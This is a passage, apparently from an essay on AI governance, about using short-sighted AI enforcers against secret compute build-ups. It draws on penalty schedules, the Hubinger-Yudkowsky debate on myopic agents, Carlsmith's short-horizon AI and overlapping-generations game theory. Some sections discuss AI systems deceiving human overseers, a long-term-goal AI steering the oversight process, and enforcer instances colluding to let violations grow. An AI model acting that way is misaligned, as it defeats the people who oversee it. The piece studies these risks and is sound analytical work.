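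A broader rule closes more routes but catches more innocent people. Suppose 10,000 firms buy industrial chillers each year and five of them are preparing secret data centres. If each investigation loses 1 point and each project stopped saves 100, investigating every buyer loses 10,000 points and saves 500. Even without discounting, at least one buyer in a hundred would have to be guilty for the savings to cover the losses. The earliest steps in a build-up are often ones that thousands of honest firms also take.

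### Approval from someone who looks ahead

Non-myopic approval works better against routes that nobody listed. An overseer with a discount factor of 0.9 looks at the evidence about the secret data centre, values the prevented harm at about 12 points and awards them to the enforcer today. The enforcer nets 11 points for closing the site and doesn't need to know why the overseer approves.

This arrangement relies on the overseer to foresee threats, so a patient violator will try to mislead the overseer. The violator can hire respected people to explain away the missing chips, or keep each month's evidence just short of alarming. If the overseer watches 1,000 companies and has time to look closely at only 50 a month, a violator can avoid a close look by appearing less suspicious than those 50.

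The overseer may not be far-sighted either. A minister with a year left in office who counts only the harm within that year has no more reason than the myopic enforcer to act on a threat 20 months away. A company that knows the electoral calendar can time its build-up accordingly. Governments can't safely improve the overseer's judgement by tying approval to results, because doing so brought back the long-range cheating in the loan experiment.

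### A standing schedule of penalties

Governments could also fix the response in advance by publishing a table that sets a penalty for each size of shortfall in the external record. The enforcer looks up the shortfall, imposes the penalty and earns its points for matching the table. It doesn't need to plan ahead, because the drafters consider the long term when they set the penalties, and a company that plans for years will also take years of penalties into account.

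Suppose the finished project is worth 100 points to the company, which has a discount factor of 0.95 per episode. At the start, 20 episodes before completion, the project is worth 100 × 0.95²⁰, or about 36 points. A penalty in each of those episodes has a total present value of 12.8 times its size, so any penalty above 2.8 points per episode makes the project unprofitable. If the record reveals the shortfall in only a quarter of the episodes, the penalty has to be four times as large, or about 11 points.

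One advantage of a myopic enforcer is that the company has more reason to believe its threat. A patient enforcer might accept a settlement, or waive a penalty in return for a favour next year. A myopic one scores only by applying the table today, so it has nothing to gain from a deal about next year.

The penalty schedule fails if the company can change what the record shows. If the first 100 missing chips carry no penalty, a company with ten subsidiaries can take 90 through each and pay nothing. Penalties are also hard to time. A large penalty at the end may be impossible to collect from a company or state that by then controls a dangerous AI. But early penalties rest on the weakest evidence, since a small monthly shortfall can take years to stand out from measurement error. A refundable deposit might help. The company would pay it when the shortfall appeared and get it back if the chips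 turned up, though a determined government might pay and carry on.

### Moving the foresight elsewhere

All of these methods leave the long-range planning to someone or something else. One objection is that a planner capable enough to beat a patient violator may be as dangerous as the far-sighted enforcer people were trying to avoid, while the violator will outplan any planner weak enough to be safe.

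Evan Hubinger faced a version of this objection after setting out a positive case for prosaic alignment, which aims to make AI safe with roughly today's machine-learning methods. The first step of his plan was to describe a class of agents that could do everything people want from advanced AI but would never have a reason to deceive. He thought myopic agents could form such a class. He argued that a myopic agent might even run a company well by imitating a far-sighted process that people already trusted.

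Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied that the far-sightedness is in the work itself. If an AI designs a machine with carefully chosen effects days later, he argued, something must have reasoned about those effects, even if the parts doing the reasoning were short-sighted.

Hubinger agreed that the agent would have to understand long-term consequences, but said that it wouldn't be trying to bring them about. Its only objective would be to choose the action closest to what the trusted process would do. It would think about next year because the trusted process would, and it would have no reason of its own to deceive anyone.

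Another participant then argued that a faithful imitation of a deceptive planner would deceive, while an imitation too crude to pick up the deception would probably miss the useful planning as well. Hubinger proposed imitating only processes that wouldn't deceive, such as an imaginary hierarchy of people who answer questions by consulting copies of themselves. Nobody could run the hierarchy directly, so an imitation would add speed.

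He conceded that this particular hierarchy probably wasn't capable enough, and that a model trained simply to imitate it would most likely end up with some other goal that happened to produce similar behaviour. His plan therefore required a way to check whether a model really belonged to the safe class, which he guessed would be the hardest part. His critics thought even describing the class was harder than he believed, because a system that can plan for the long term needs only a small change to plan for its own ends.

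Hubinger's reply works better for an enforcer than for the inventive systems he and Yudkowsky were discussing. To close an unregistered cluster, an enforcer only has to recognise it, not imitate the people who wrote the rule or reproduce their reasoning. Those people could already plan ahead, and the enforcer doesn't make them any better at it. So for rules and penalty schedules, foresight that is too weak is a more serious worry than foresight that is dangerous.

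The danger returns if the far-sighted overseer is itself an AI with long-term goals, because the kind of system governments feared having on the inspection team would then be directing it.

### Getting foresight from short-sighted systems

People who write rules could get help from AI without building a far-sighted one. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. They ask an AI for a plan, and then for next steps as circumstances change. The AI cares only about the reward it gets for each suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of the reward. If the person can recognise good steps but not invent them, the AI can best earn its reward today by suggesting steps that lead to the billion dollars.

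The AI in this example plans a year ahead, but only because a human rewards such plans now. Carlsmith thinks this is quite a bit safer than giving an AI the year-long goal directly. If the AI learns to fool the person, the likely result is a plan that looks good but fails, rather than one designed to help the AI take over.

Carlsmith lists four reasons why someone might remain pessimistic:

- The most important tasks may be too hard for people even to check.
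- Developers may not be able to build systems that care only about the short term.
- Someone could fairly easily turn such a system into a dangerous long-term planner.
- Systems trained directly on long-term goals may simply work better.

Undiscovered loopholes are a particular problem for treaties. Experts can check that a proposed amendment blocks a known loophole, but they can't easily check that no others remain. They could pay people or use other short-sighted AIs to look for more, but a violator with several years to search may still find one they missed.

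Carlsmith expects people to train AIs with long-term goals anyway. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman are more optimistic that short-term systems could compete. They compare a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers to one run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would have much of an advantage. People can judge an engineer's work on its own merits, for example by testing a bridge design before the bridge is built, whereas nobody can judge a ten-year strategy with confidence until someone has tried it.

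Their main argument is that skill matters less over longer time horizons. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but over long periods no model does much better than the historical average. They also cite Swedish army tests, in which future chief executives and politicians scored lower than future doctors and engineers. Critics replied that the scores are weak evidence, because leaders also need charisma and luck, and selecting for those lowers the average score even if intelligence helps.

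Barak and Edelman add that long tasks are hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end, 36 percent of 20-step attempts succeed, but only 0.6 percent of 100-step attempts do. Developers have trained AI agents on much longer tasks since Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022, which weakens this part of their argument.

A more lasting objection is that some long-term plans don't depend on prediction. One critic pointed out that acquiring resources doesn't run into the same limits as forecasting the weather. A company can stockpile chips without knowing what the world will be like in five years, because the chips will probably be useful anyway. But this also helps the people who write the rules, because they only have to predict that a violator will need chips, not how it will use them. A rule aimed at a resource that every route to a violation requires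 should therefore last longer than one aimed at a particular route.

### Short-lived members of a lasting organisation

Economists have studied organisations as another possible source of foresight, since an organisation's customs can outlast its members. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that belonging to an organisation with no end date changes the incentives of people with finite careers, so that they cooperate more than a one-period model predicts. Giving the youngest workers the hardest tasks can also be optimal.

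Dickson and Shepsle, in *Working and Shirking*, prove a version of this result. Each generation has N members, who stay for T periods and don't discount the future. In each period, all members decide at the same time whether to work. A member who works loses c and adds 1 to a benefit that every member receives in full. Since c is greater than 1, a member who works is worse off in that period than if they had rested. Suppose members are expected to work for their first k periods and rest afterwards, and everyone permanently stops working if anyone shirks during their first k periods. Dickson and Shepsle prove that nobody gains by breaking this custom if Nk is at least c and k is less than T.

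For example, suppose each generation has one member, who works for the first four periods of a five-period career at a cost of 3 per period. Four people are always working, so everyone receives 4 per period. A member who works in the fourth period gets 4 − 3 = 1 then and 4 in the last period, or 5 in total. A member who shirks in the fourth period gets 3 then, from the other three workers, and nothing afterwards.

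The custom can't make anyone work in their last period, because they have no future benefits to lose. A fully myopic enforcer is always in that position. If careers last one period, the only custom that survives is that nobody works. If members of the five-period organisation discounted the future, the custom would hold only if their discount factor γ were above about 0.64, and the youngest would be the first to break it because their reward is furthest away.

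Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved more broadly that overlapping generations of players can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome, whatever game they play in each period, as long as their lives and the overlaps between them are long enough. An enforcer instance that works on one inspection and cares about nothing else has neither a long life nor a meaningful overlap with other instances.

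Even when the conditions hold, people may not cooperate as the theory allows. In Xu and Potters's (2018) *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations*, some two-person organisations replaced one member at a time and others replaced both at once. Newcomers who joined an existing member responded to what had happened before they arrived, but this wasn't enough to raise cooperation substantially.

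### When members know only the recent past

The custom that Dickson and Shepsle describe also requires every member to know whether anyone has shirked in the past. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, asked what happens if they don't. In his model economy, each young person can give something to the old and hope to receive the same later.

The difficulty is telling punishment from selfishness. Suppose Anna gives nothing to her elders, and Ben punishes her by giving her nothing when she is old. Clara should reward Ben if she knows what Anna did, but if she sees only that Ben gave nothing, she may punish him too. Ben can foresee this, so he has less reason to punish Anna.

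Bhaskar proved that even mild limits on what people know prevent them from sustaining these gifts with non-random strategies. Random strategies can sustain the gifts with very little information, but only if people are exactly indifferent between their options. If small random differences in taste break that indifference, nobody gives anything. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, also found that cooperation fails in certain classes of games when newcomers can see only recent history.

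*A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013) generalised the argument to games in which players move one at a time and everyone, except possibly one long-lived player, has a limited life and can't see far into the past. In any equilibrium that survives small random changes in payoffs, players respond only to the present *state*, the facts that still affect someone's payoffs.

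They illustrate this with a chain store that faces a new rival in each period. The store can fight a rival that enters, at a cost, or let it in. The game also models deterrence, with the store as an enforcer and the rivals as would-be violators. Suppose each rival sees only the previous period and enters only if the store gave in then. A patient store would fight every time to keep its reputation. But a rival that understood this would expect a fight whatever it had just seen, and would stay out even after the store had given in, so the rivals wouldn't follow the supposed strategy. Once small payoff changes rule out strategies that rely on indifference, the rivals always enter and the store always gives in.

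### How a record can restore deterrence

Bhaskar and colleagues also describe cases where the theorem doesn't apply, and two of them resemble an external record. In one, each player sees the sum of the last two players' actions instead of just the last action. A player who works loses 1, but gains 2 if the next player works. Everyone works as long as the sum is 2. If someone shirks, the next player sees a sum of 1, believes that the latest player shirked, and stops working too. The sum includes earlier behaviour, much like a running total, and players cooperate here with less information than they would have if they saw the last action directly.

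In the other case, a one-bit public record shows whether the store has ever given in to a rival. Rivals stay out as long as the record is clean and enter once it isn't, and this equilibrium survives small changes in payoffs. So one bit of public record can restore the deterrence that is lost when memories are short.

It can't replace the store's patience, though. Suppose a period without entry is worth 1 to the store, letting a rival in is worth 0, and a fight costs c. Fighting once to keep a clean record is worthwhile if

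−c + γ + γ² + γ³ + … > 0, which means γ > c ÷ (1 + c)

If fighting a rival costs the store 4, fighting is worthwhile only if the store's discount factor, γ, is above 0.8. If γ is zero, the store gives in to the first rival, and all the others see from the record that they can enter.

Letting short-lived enforcers write the record would also be risky. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that even when players can pass information to their successors, there is an equilibrium in which nobody does. They also suspect that an owner about to sell a firm would report whatever history raised the price. A registry kept by someone else does not rely on such reports.

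The table compares the main assumptions of these results with the situation of an AI enforcer.

| Assumption | Where it matters | Does it hold for a fully myopic AI enforcer? |
|---|---|---|
| Members care about several periods | Cremer; Dickson and Shepsle; Kandori | No, each instance cares about one episode |
| Everyone knows the history | Dickson and Shepsle | Yes, if an external record is complete and readable |
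| Players see only recent events | Bhaskar; Yoon; Bhaskar and colleagues | Yes with regularly erased notes, but not with a complete record |
| Payoffs vary slightly at random | Bhaskar; Bhaskar and colleagues | Probably, since overseers don't score perfectly consistently |
| Players move one at a time | Bhaskar and colleagues | Often, if a company acts and an inspector then responds |
| Payoffs come from the game itself | All of them | No, designers choose what earns points |

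Designers have an option, shown in the last row, that the chain store lacks. They can reward the enforcer immediately for responding correctly to the record, which makes the record part of the state that affects its payoffs. A one-bit entry such as "this company has broken the rule before" can then trigger a harsher penalty even from an enforcer with γ at zero. Because the enforcer still ignores future consequences, someone who considers them has to decide how much the entry should affect its reward.

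These results also matter for deals in which enforcers let violations grow for one another. Such a deal is fragile among instances that care about only a single episode. But a government might give each instance several inspections that overlap with its successor's, so that it could hand over its cases. If the instances then cared about their total score, they would have the longer lives and overlaps that Kandori's theorem requires, and a complete record would help them see who had kept the deal.
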